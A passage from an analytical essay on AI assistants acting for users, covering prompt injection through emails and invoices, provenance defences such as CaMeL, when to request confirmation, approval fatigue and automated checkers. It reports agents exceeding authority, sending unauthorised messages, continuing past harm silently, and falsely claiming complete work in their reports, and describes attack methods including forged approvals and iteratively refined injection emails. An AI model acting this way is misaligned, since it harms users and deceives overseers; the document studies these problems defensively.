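The rule doesn't directly prevent the purchase in case D either. The supplier made an offer rather than giving an instruction, and nobody tricked the assistant into treating it as one. A different part of the chain of command applies here. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the chain of command also covers requests that leave out details, which the model has to fill in while controlling the real-world effects of its actions. The 2025 Spec forbids the model from pursuing goals that the user's instructions neither state nor logically require, and paying what one owes doesn't require buying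 anything new.

A user can also explicitly give an assistant authority to act on someone else's words, by saying "do what the email asks". This authority probably doesn't cover everything the email might contain. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on a company's internal wiki. Somebody has tampered with the page, so the instructions now include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access. The assistant should question these steps before taking them, even though the user told it to follow the page.

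People can also limit the authority they lend to a single purpose. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences, but to ignore anything in them that would change the substance of its answers. The customer has written that the assistant should thank them for shopping there and grant any shipping discount they request. The assistant should thank the customer but refuse the discount.

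Most users don't make such careful distinctions. If a landlord emails a form and the tenant says "do what it asks", the instruction clearly covers filling in the tenant's name and address but not sending the landlord the tenant's bank password. Many requests fall between these, such as one for three months of bank statements. The assistant then has to guess what the tenant would have expected the email to ask for, which is the same question raised earlier about the scope of consent.

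### When the context is false

Some attacks contain nothing that looks like an order to an AI. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data therefore misses a growing share of attacks. They imagine an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant should help only if the approval is real. A defence that stops the assistant from relying on anything in the email will also block requests that were genuinely approved.

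Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their alternative on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on five questions: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people share it. For example, a laboratory may properly send a patient's test results to a doctor, but the doctor may not properly send them to the patient's employer. They apply the same five questions to actions. An attacker succeeds by giving a false answer to one of them that, if true, would make the action appropriate. The impostor in case B, for instance, lies about who the sender is.

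To test existing defences, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed some prior authority, such as a company policy allowing the assistant to reply. The other version made an ordinary request without that claim. Two prompt-injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

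That result reflects less badly on the programs than it seems to, because neither version is an attack in itself and the programs weren't given the user's request. It still supports the paper's point that whether the assistant may reply depends on what the user authorised, which a program can't determine from the email alone.

The researchers then gave the emails to two assistants whose user had asked only for a summary. The first ran on Llama 3.3, an open model, and the second on SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training to resist prompt injection. Neither should have sent anything:

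| Model | Sent a reply when the email claimed authority | Sent a reply when it made no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SecAlign | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The extra training apparently made things worse. This result may not generalise, because the assistants' standing instructions let them act on requests that matched verifiable company policy, and an acknowledgement rarely does much harm. Both models also sent nothing when the researchers tried 4,300 cruder attacks that people had written for an earlier competition. However, when the user had asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of those attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. A user would want to know that someone is trying to redirect their assistant, so teaching a model to disregard the attempt isn't enough.

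In one experiment, an AI model wrote emails meant to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply its user hadn't authorised, and revised them after each failure. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of 150 scenarios, but with up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7%. The emails that worked usually contained fake evidence that the user had already approved the reply. Without further changes, the best of them also worked on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

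The attacker could read the target's standing instructions and received feedback on every attempt, which a stranger often could not. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. Still, a developer who had tested only the original emails would have reported a failure rate below 1%.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Assistants also mixed up what they were allowed to do when nobody was trying to fool them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user hadn't. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero.

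Having handled legitimate requests from the same person also helped. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 300 scenarios in which a user let a particular person ask the assistant for one kind of help, and that person then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 29.9% of these requests when it had no history with the person, but only 7.0% when it had already handled some legitimate requests from them. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Both models still carried out more than 90% of the legitimate requests, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act.

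These results suggest that users can reduce such mistakes by stating their limits, though few will think of every limit in advance. If an assistant relies on history, an attacker who can influence the early exchanges may give it a false idea of what the user allows. This risk may grow as developers encourage models to use more of what they remember. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

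### Can any policy stop every attack?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop all attacks of this kind without also refusing some genuine requests. In outline, the argument is:

1. The assistant can verify some of what it observes but not all of it.
2. Suppose that two situations look the same to the assistant. In one, the request is genuine. In the other, an attacker has made it look genuine without contradicting anything the assistant can verify.
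3. Since the assistant observes the same thing in both situations, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both.
4. It therefore obeys the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*.

The two error rates add up to 1 under any policy. Cases A and B are a pair like this if the impostor's email is as convincing as the real supplier's. An assistant that pays the real supplier nine times out of ten will then pay the impostor just as often.

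A developer can still choose which error to risk. If delaying a genuine payment costs the user $50 and paying an impostor costs $4,800, the assistant should pay only if the probability that the email is genuine is above 4,800 ÷ 4,850, or about 99%.

The proof depends on the second step, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show there will always be such a pair. Whether there is one depends on what the assistant can check. The best reply to them is therefore that an assistant doesn't have to work out whether a story is true if it can check the action the story is meant to justify. An attacker can invent any number of reasons for paying a new account, but none will work if the assistant pays only accounts that the supplier has confirmed through a separate, secure channel. Cases A and B then look different to the assistant, because only the real supplier can confirm its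 account.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would answer that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new contexts. But there are only a few ways to move money out of an account, and a developer can put a check on each of them. There is no similar list of which emails deserve a reply or what a user would be willing to tell a colleague. Their objection therefore seems serious for assistants that handle correspondence and negotiate, but much less so for an assistant that only pays bills.

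### Enforcing the rule in software

A developer can enforce the rule with ordinary software around the model instead of relying on the model to follow it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two models. One receives the user's request but not the documents, and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the documents and extracts facts, such as an amount or a date, but has no access to tools. The software that runs the plan records the source of each piece of information, called its provenance, and checks it before every action.

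In case C, the hidden text can't add a step to the plan, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the invoice. The text might still lead the second model to extract the wrong account number. But the software tracks where the number came from, and can block payment to any account that didn't come from the user or the firm's own records. The same check stops the payment to the impostor in case B. It also stops the genuine payment in case A, at least until someone confirms the new account. The upgrade in case D fails because a plan for paying bills has no step for accepting offers.

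Debenedetti and colleagues measured how this protection affects performance on a standard set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

Isolation may be a greater drawback for users who want an assistant to respond to what it finds. "Do what the email asks" is difficult for CaMeL because its planning model can't read the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to isolation in general because it also blocks actions that a true statement in an email would have justified. They would combine the two approaches, with the model judging what is appropriate in context and a separate layer of software checking claims against reliable records.

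Provenance tracking also works only if every part of the product preserves the labels. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may combine a model, plug-ins, search systems and other agents from different contributors. If a plug-in summarises an email and passes the summary on without a label, the next component may treat the email's contents as the user's words. Even an accurate label shows only where a statement came from. If the impostor in case B has broken into the supplier's real email account, the software will correctly record that the false bank details came from the supplier's address.

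For payments, the protection matters more than these limits. A firm can accept a rule that delays payments to new accounts, and the user doesn't have to trust the model to detect every trick. It would be harder to accept an assistant that could never change its plans because of an email, so users will probably have to rely more on the model's training for ordinary correspondence.

### Whose act is it when the assistant obeys an outsider?

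In case C, the assistant obeys someone with no authority over it and does something the user plainly didn't want. Calling this payment the user's describes it poorly, even if a bank's terms treat it as authorised. The user never read the supplier's email in case A either, and that payment is theirs, so not having read the invoice doesn't explain the difference. The payment in case B is closer to being the user's, because the assistant took orders from nobody else and failed at the task.

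Forged approvals share features with both case B and case C. If an email convinces the assistant that the user has already agreed to something, the assistant is trying to obey the user, as in case B. But the user never agreed, and the attacker supplied all the content of the supposed agreement, as in case C. The act should therefore count as the attacker's. The assistant's sincere mistake doesn't turn the attacker's words into the user's, and agency law likewise requires actual authority to come from the principal's own words or conduct.

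If the user said "do what the email asks", they have adopted the sender's request as their own, at least as far as they could have expected it to go. Someone who lets an assistant follow a landlord's emailed instructions for filling in a form can't disown the form because they never read the instructions, but they can disown a payment made because of an unexpected request in the same email.

The same reasoning applies to words from anyone ranked above the user. Suppose the assistant in case D accepted the upgrade because its developer had secretly told it to favour partner firms. The developer's instruction outranks the user's request, but that only determines which one the assistant should follow. The user didn't ask for the upgrade and didn't know about the instruction, so the purchase would be more the developer's doing than the user's.

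## When should an assistant ask first, and does asking give the user real control?

An assistant that can't tell whether the user wants an action taken can ask them to confirm it first. Approving every step would bring back most of the work the user wanted to avoid, so the assistant has to choose when to ask. The user also has to understand each request, because clicking "approve" without knowing what it allows gives them very little control.

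### A rule for when to ask

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption. As a formula, the assistant should ask if

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the user would reject the action if they understood it.
- d is the chance that the user notices the problem when asked, and says no.
- L is the loss if the unwanted action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of interrupting the user.

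Suppose the user would reject 2% of the assistant's payments, notices 60% of the bad ones when asked, and loses 50 cents' worth of time to each question. For the $4,800 payment, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $4,800 = $57.60, so the assistant should ask. For a $5 purchase, asking prevents an expected loss of only $0.06, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile for payments above about $42.

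The computer scientist Eric Horvitz developed expected-utility models for deciding when software should step in. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that such models cover single decisions, whereas an assistant's early mistake can spoil every later step. Their model spaces out checks to minimise the expected total time for a task, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the steps after it. In a test with 48 people who monitored AI agents and repaired their mistakes, tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the earlier checks. The model accounts for time but not money, so it is better suited to work that someone can redo, such as a spreadsheet, than to a payment that nobody can recover.

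### When users stop reading

Now suppose the user has approved so many harmless requests that they click "approve" out of habit, and d falls to 0.05. If the assistant doesn't ask about the $4,800 payment, the expected loss is $96. Asking an attentive user would reduce it to $38.40, but asking the habitual user reduces it by only $4.80, to $91.20.

Asking is still worthwhile under the formula, because $4.80 is more than 50 cents, but 95 of every 100 bad payments would go through with the user's approval. The smallest payment worth asking about also rises from $42 to $500, so the assistant would no longer ask about a bad $300 payment.

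The formula treats d as fixed, although each question can lower it. Suppose an assistant asks about 50 purchases of $5 each, and answering wears down the user's attention. Together, the questions prevent at most $3 of expected loss, but they raise the expected loss on the next $4,800 payment by $52.80. The cost of a question should therefore include its effect on how carefully the user will read the next one.

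A fall to 0.05 is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with automated checks.

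In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% if 2% of the requests were bad. Better evidence of fatigue is Anthropic's finding that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A short command that looks routine can run a script containing anything.

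Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A product that treats their past approvals as evidence of what they want would count a habit as permission. Attackers could also exploit the habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that tire users into approving requests. The hidden text in an invoice, for example, might make the assistant ask several harmless questions before the harmful one.

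Security researchers saw the same problem long before AI assistants. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. But people don't ignore every warning. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. The two browsers had different users and showed warnings in somewhat different situations, but the gap suggests that a warning's design affects how many people stop.

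### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best when the loss can be measured in money and falls on the user. If an action can be undone, L is only the effort or expense of undoing it. If it can't, L is the whole loss, and the assistant can't correct the mistake if it underestimated p. Nobody can sensibly put a monetary value on the only copy of a family's photographs, so an assistant should ask before deleting them, however unlikely it thinks an objection is.

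The assistant must also ask in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks after an irreversible action, "the interaction is notification rather than control". Outsiders often can't tell when a product will ask. Of the 63 papers and other public documents that *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited, 40 clearly showed how agents used tools, but only 6 clearly showed where an agent would stop for a check.

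An assistant that counts only the user's losses will also ask too rarely about actions that harm other people. If hidden text makes the assistant forward a colleague's medical note to a stranger, the user may lose nothing. If we count the colleague's loss as $20,000 and keep the original values of p and d, the result is $240, which easily justifies a question. Even then, the colleague would suffer if the user answered carelessly.

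Some acts, such as voting, making a will or signing a sworn statement, need the user's own decision to have their proper legal effect. Someone who signs a sworn statement declares that they believe its contents are true. If an assistant writes the statement and asks only "Submit form?", the user may swear to something they have never read. The assistant should show the user the statement and leave the declaration to them, however small the possible loss, because making the decision is part of the act.

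The formula also requires an estimate of p, which the assistant may be the wrong one to make. In case C, an assistant that has accepted the hidden instructions may see no reason for the user to object. Ordinary software around the model should therefore trigger some questions automatically, for example when money would go to an account the user has never paid.

### Two ways to ask about the same payment

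In case B, where an impostor has emailed false bank details, the assistant could show the user either of these requests:

- **Short:** "Pay supplier $4,800?"
- **Full:** "Pay supplier $4,800 into a new account? The account details came from an email you haven't opened."

Even a very careful user would approve the short request, because they know that they owe the supplier $4,800. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that requests with no context leave users "essentially guessing", but this user doesn't know there is anything to guess about.

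A user who approves the short request has authorised paying the supplier, but the payment goes to someone else. The request doesn't explain why the assistant chose that account, and although the user could stop the payment, they have no reason to. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for the choice of account. In one respect the short request is worse than none, because it creates a record of approval that a developer or bank can use against the user.

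The full request supports ownership because it shows the user what has changed and where the change came from. They can then phone the supplier on a number they already have. If they approve without checking, they still haven't agreed to pay a thief, but they have knowingly accepted an unverified account, and it is fair to ask them why. The request doesn't show whether the email is genuine, so it would appear in case A too, where checking would take the user a phone call.

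*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes four principles for such requests. A request should repeat the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and let the user check the evidence. The details should come from the software's records, not the assistant's description. That matters in case C because the hidden text could also make the assistant write a reassuring question.

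The combined effect matters when each step looks harmless. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the full invoice data into a file. It then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the user can spot the problem only if the request shows what is in the file.

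To test the principles, the researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
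| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, organising the facts around the effect reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included no benefit.

If we take these results as values of d, replacing the short description with the best request raises d from 0.45 to about 0.76. For the $4,800 payment, that prevents about $30 more in expected loss and takes the user roughly 17 seconds longer. People also rejected more of the safe actions, which in case A would mean paying a real supplier late. The true benefit may be smaller, because people who see an unsafe request half the time are probably more alert than people who see one a month.

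A good request also gives the user choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling the user whether the action can be undone. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who changes the details before the action runs. In case B, the assistant could offer to pay the account on file or hold the payment while the user phones the supplier. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant should treat that as a no.

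### Can people supervise an assistant well?

Even a detailed account of what an assistant did may not help people find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an assistant that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, although people could watch the assistant work and correct it. Another participant, who was ordering pizza and side dishes, believed a log entry showing that the assistant had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

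The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the assistant's process had seemed reasonable. A clear explanation can therefore reassure users without making them more accurate, which is a good reason to put the one decisive fact in the assistant's request.

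Visible failures are much easier to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified the faults when the code failed a check, but when it passed, they often missed the faults and felt confident. The payment in case B is like the faulty code that passed, because the money leaves the account normally and nothing appears wrong.

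Users do even worse when someone has compromised the assistant. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with a compromised assistant, such as choosing between job applicants when one CV contained a hidden note. Fewer than one in ten noticed the deception. The researchers concluded that warnings should interrupt the user's work and be easy to verify.

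Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used manipulative websites themselves and also oversaw an agent using them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervising helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents also erodes the skills that oversight requires, especially for rare events.

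People sometimes approve an action because they like it, not because they missed something. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant proposed seven actions that went beyond its task, including phoning the airport, which almost everyone allowed, and buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve everything allowed 40.3% of the seven. Those who had set their own standing rules allowed 66.8% of the ones they were asked about, though their rules determined which ones those were, and some of these participants joined the study later. Someone who reads "Buy a $25 lounge pass?" and says yes has authorised the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original request, whereas the user who approves the short request in case B has been fooled.

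### Teaching an assistant when to ask

OpenAI built confirmations into Operator, an early assistant that used a web browser for people. The *Operator System Card* describes requests for approval before critical actions, refusal of some high-risk tasks, and monitoring for threats. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it trained the model on additional examples of when to ask and when to refuse. Operator asked before finalising transactions, and its "Watch Mode" required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email.

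Training that rewards only finished tasks can work against such examples. Suppose a model gets one point for finishing a task and none for leaving it unfinished, and nobody answers its questions during training. A model that stops to ask gets nothing. If p, the probability that the action is unwanted, is 0.02, a model that goes ahead earns its point 98% of the time. Asking is the better choice only if the penalty for an unwanted action is more than 49 points.

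A developer can fix much of this by adding a simulated user who answers correctly. If each question lowers the model's score by 0.05 points, a penalty above 1.5 points is enough to make asking worthwhile. The developer must also not set the penalty too high. At 49 points, the model would score highest by asking whenever the chance of an objection was above 0.1%, and a real user would soon lose patience.

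Instructions added after training can also discourage questions. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested models in an agent framework that told every model to "Keep working until the task is actually complete". An assistant that follows this instruction too literally may treat a reason to stop as an obstacle. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do something after a user refuses permission. That is helpful if the user objected to the method, but not if they objected to the result.

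An assistant may recognise a problem without telling the user. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate computers on tasks where the only sign of harm appeared on a screen along the way. The agents generally reached that screen, but many carried on, almost always without telling the user. Developers therefore need to test whether an assistant acts on problems it encounters during a task, as well as whether it recognises them when asked.

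Such tests should count both the times an assistant fails to ask when it should and the times it asks needlessly, because a developer can eliminate either error by accepting more of the other. In part of Yan's study, a Claude model decided which of the 18 actions to refer to the user. It referred all 7 that went beyond the task, but also 3 of the 11 that the task required. Participants still approved the 7 actions 46.1% of the time, so asking at the right moments didn't ensure that people rejected actions beyond the task.

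Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a separate model that checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, the assistant looks for a safer method or asks the user. The checker needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone too far. That 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the system didn't check some file edits.

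When dangerous actions are rare, most of a checker's blocks can be needless even if it seldom blocks a safe action. If 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a checker with Anthropic's error rates would catch about 8 of them and needlessly block about 40 safe ones. If it asked the user about every action it blocked, about five out of six questions would be false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the assistant to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is the same problem as deciding how much a user consents to in advance, and Anthropic reports that it hasn't found a satisfactory way to fix it by rewording the checker's instructions.

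### Alternatives to approving every step

Developers can reduce the number of questions by limiting what the assistant may do, asking about the whole plan, delaying the action, or having software approve it. The arrangements protect against different things:

| Arrangement | Case B: $4,800 to an impostor | Case D: an upgrade at $40 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit of $1,000 | Holds the payment until the user approves it | Allows it |
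| Approved plan to pay invoices at the accounts on file | Blocks it, if software enforces the plan | Blocks it, if software enforces the plan |
| One-day delay with a notice | Stops it only if the user reads the notice and checks | Gives the user a day to cancel |
| Automated approval | Stops it only if the checker knows the account is unverified | Should stop it, since the user asked only to pay bills |

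A spending limit caps the possible loss, L, even if the user never reads anything. It doesn't prevent small unwanted purchases, and a limit high enough for ordinary bills may also be high enough to make theft worthwhile. When a payment exceeds the limit, the user must decide whether to approve it, and still needs the full request to decide well.

People seem to take plans more seriously than single steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a better plan, but even these suggest that users read the plan. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. In case B, "Pay the supplier" is a good plan, and only the account number is wrong. Plan approval would help there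 only if the plan named the account and the software required a new approval when the account changed.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends making actions easier to undo, for example by writing drafts, moving deleted files to a recycle bin or carrying out a task in stages. Delaying a payment similarly lets the user cancel it until the money leaves. But a delay helps only if somebody learns about the problem in time. In the incident record that Vogel cites, security controls detected only 11 of the 59 incidents. A one-day delay would therefore need a notice that gives the user a reason to check the payment.

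Automated approval has the best published results against dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers had caught the same commands 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm to test three Claude models with automated approval on, and none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. Those attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and only 0.09% succeeded on average even without the added checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live computer systems.

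A checker designed for programming might not suit payments. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions, but not the documents the assistant has read, so that hidden text in them can't influence it. In case B, a checker with the same design would receive the account number but not the unread email it came from. For payments, the checker would also need provenance records like CaMeL's, which could identify the account's source without including the impostor's story.

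If the automated checker allows the payment to the impostor, the user still hasn't made a decision about the new account, so the developer can't fairly treat the checker's approval as the user's. Users also may not know how the checker decides. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial products often made people choose between frequent requests and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser.

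Combining these arrangements would work better for the inbox than using any one alone. The assistant could pay known accounts up to a limit without asking, while software held every payment to a new account and sent the user the full request. The user would see no questions most weeks, so they would be more likely to read the one prompted by the impostor's email.

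## What should an assistant report and record after it acts?

Some unwanted actions will go ahead however carefully a developer decides when an assistant should ask first. The user then needs a report and, if there is a dispute, a log. The report is a short message that the user may read for ten seconds, so it should contain what they need to object in time. The log is the full record of instructions, content, actions and approvals. Hardly anyone reads it until something goes wrong, but it has to be detailed enough to settle the dispute.

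### A report on the upgrade

In case D, the assistant pays the supplier's bill and also accepts a paid upgrade. It could report this as "Inbox cleared. Supplier paid and plan updated." All of that is true, but few users would realise that they had bought something. A better report would be:

> I bought an upgrade from your supplier that you didn't ask for. I accepted it at 9:14 this morning, and it costs $40 a month for at least 12 months (at least $480 in total). The offer was in an email headed "Your new plan", which you haven't opened. You had asked me to clear your inbox and pay what you owe, and you didn't owe this. You can cancel for free until 5 p.m. on Friday 11 December, using the button below. I also paid the supplier's $4,800 invoice into the account on file.

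The report mentions the purchase first because the user may stop reading after a line or two. It identifies the email so that the user can check the offer themselves, and gives the cancellation deadline because the user can't cancel after that.

The words "you didn't ask for" are the hardest part of the report to get right, because an assistant that had identified the upgrade as unrequested would probably not have accepted it. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on the model to detect when it has gone beyond the user's request. Ordinary software can list every new subscription, contract and payee in the report, whether or not the model classifies them as requested, and copy the amounts and times from the log.

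If an assistant reported every action at this length, users would soon ignore the reports, just as they ignore frequent requests for approval. It can report twenty payments to known accounts in a single line.

### Silence after a vague report

If the user doesn't reply to the report, the supplier or the developer may argue that the user accepted the upgrade. The strength of that argument depends on what information the report contained.

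Suppose that 100 users receive the upgrade and 80 of them would cancel it if they understood what had happened. After the vague report, only 4 of the 80 realize what happened and cancel. The other 96 users stay silent, and 20 of them, or 21%, are happy with the purchase. That is barely higher than the 20% of all users who are happy with it, so a user's silence is almost no evidence of acceptance.

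Now suppose the full report leads 72 of the 80 to cancel. Of the 28 users who stay silent, 20 (71%) are happy with the upgrade. Silence is now reasonable evidence of approval, though more than a quarter of the silent users still don't want the upgrade. Similarly, under the law on ratification, a principal can't approve an act without knowing the material facts.

### Do assistants describe their actions accurately?

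A detailed report is useful only if it is true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to explain what their review had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

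Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports in 59% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 96%, the highest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates may not apply to an assistant paying three bills. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and companies have since released newer models. The study also examined agents that claimed work they hadn't done, but in case D the user needs to hear about an action the assistant took.

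Records of ordinary use are more relevant to that problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,851 real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. They covered almost the same share of actions whether or not the programmer later had to correct the work, so a user can't tell from a report's brevity whether the work went well.

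The study also found that when an agent followed its plan, its report resembled what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. If the same is true of payments, an assistant that planned to pay the supplier but then obeyed hidden text might still report "Paid supplier, $4,800". This is an extrapolation, because the researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, and their measure would not detect a changed account number.

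Assistants may be worst at reporting their unauthorised actions. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that agents in simulated tasks often misreported such actions, and that showing them the true log before they wrote the report helped little.

Reasons are harder to check than actions, because a list of payments and opened files doesn't show why the model chose them. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The model is old now, but the experiment resembles the problem here because a piece of text changed what the model did, usually without appearing in its explanation.

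### Training assistants to report accurately

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to finish a task. If a grader sees only the final response, "I read 40 of the 60 files" may earn a lower score than a false claim to have read them all. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar grading for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

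OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more general method. After a model answers, the developer asks it for a separate report called a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. Training therefore creates no incentive to hide a broken rule in the confession.

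OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. If it had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about one violation in five. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. A confession also comes after the violation, so it can't prevent it.

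An honest report can also be wrong. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may faithfully report a mistaken judgment. In case B, the assistant believes it has paid the supplier, so "Paid supplier, $4,800" is honest but false. OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from genuine confusion of this sort. Confessions should help more in case D, because the assistant has all the facts it needs to compare the upgrade with the user's request.

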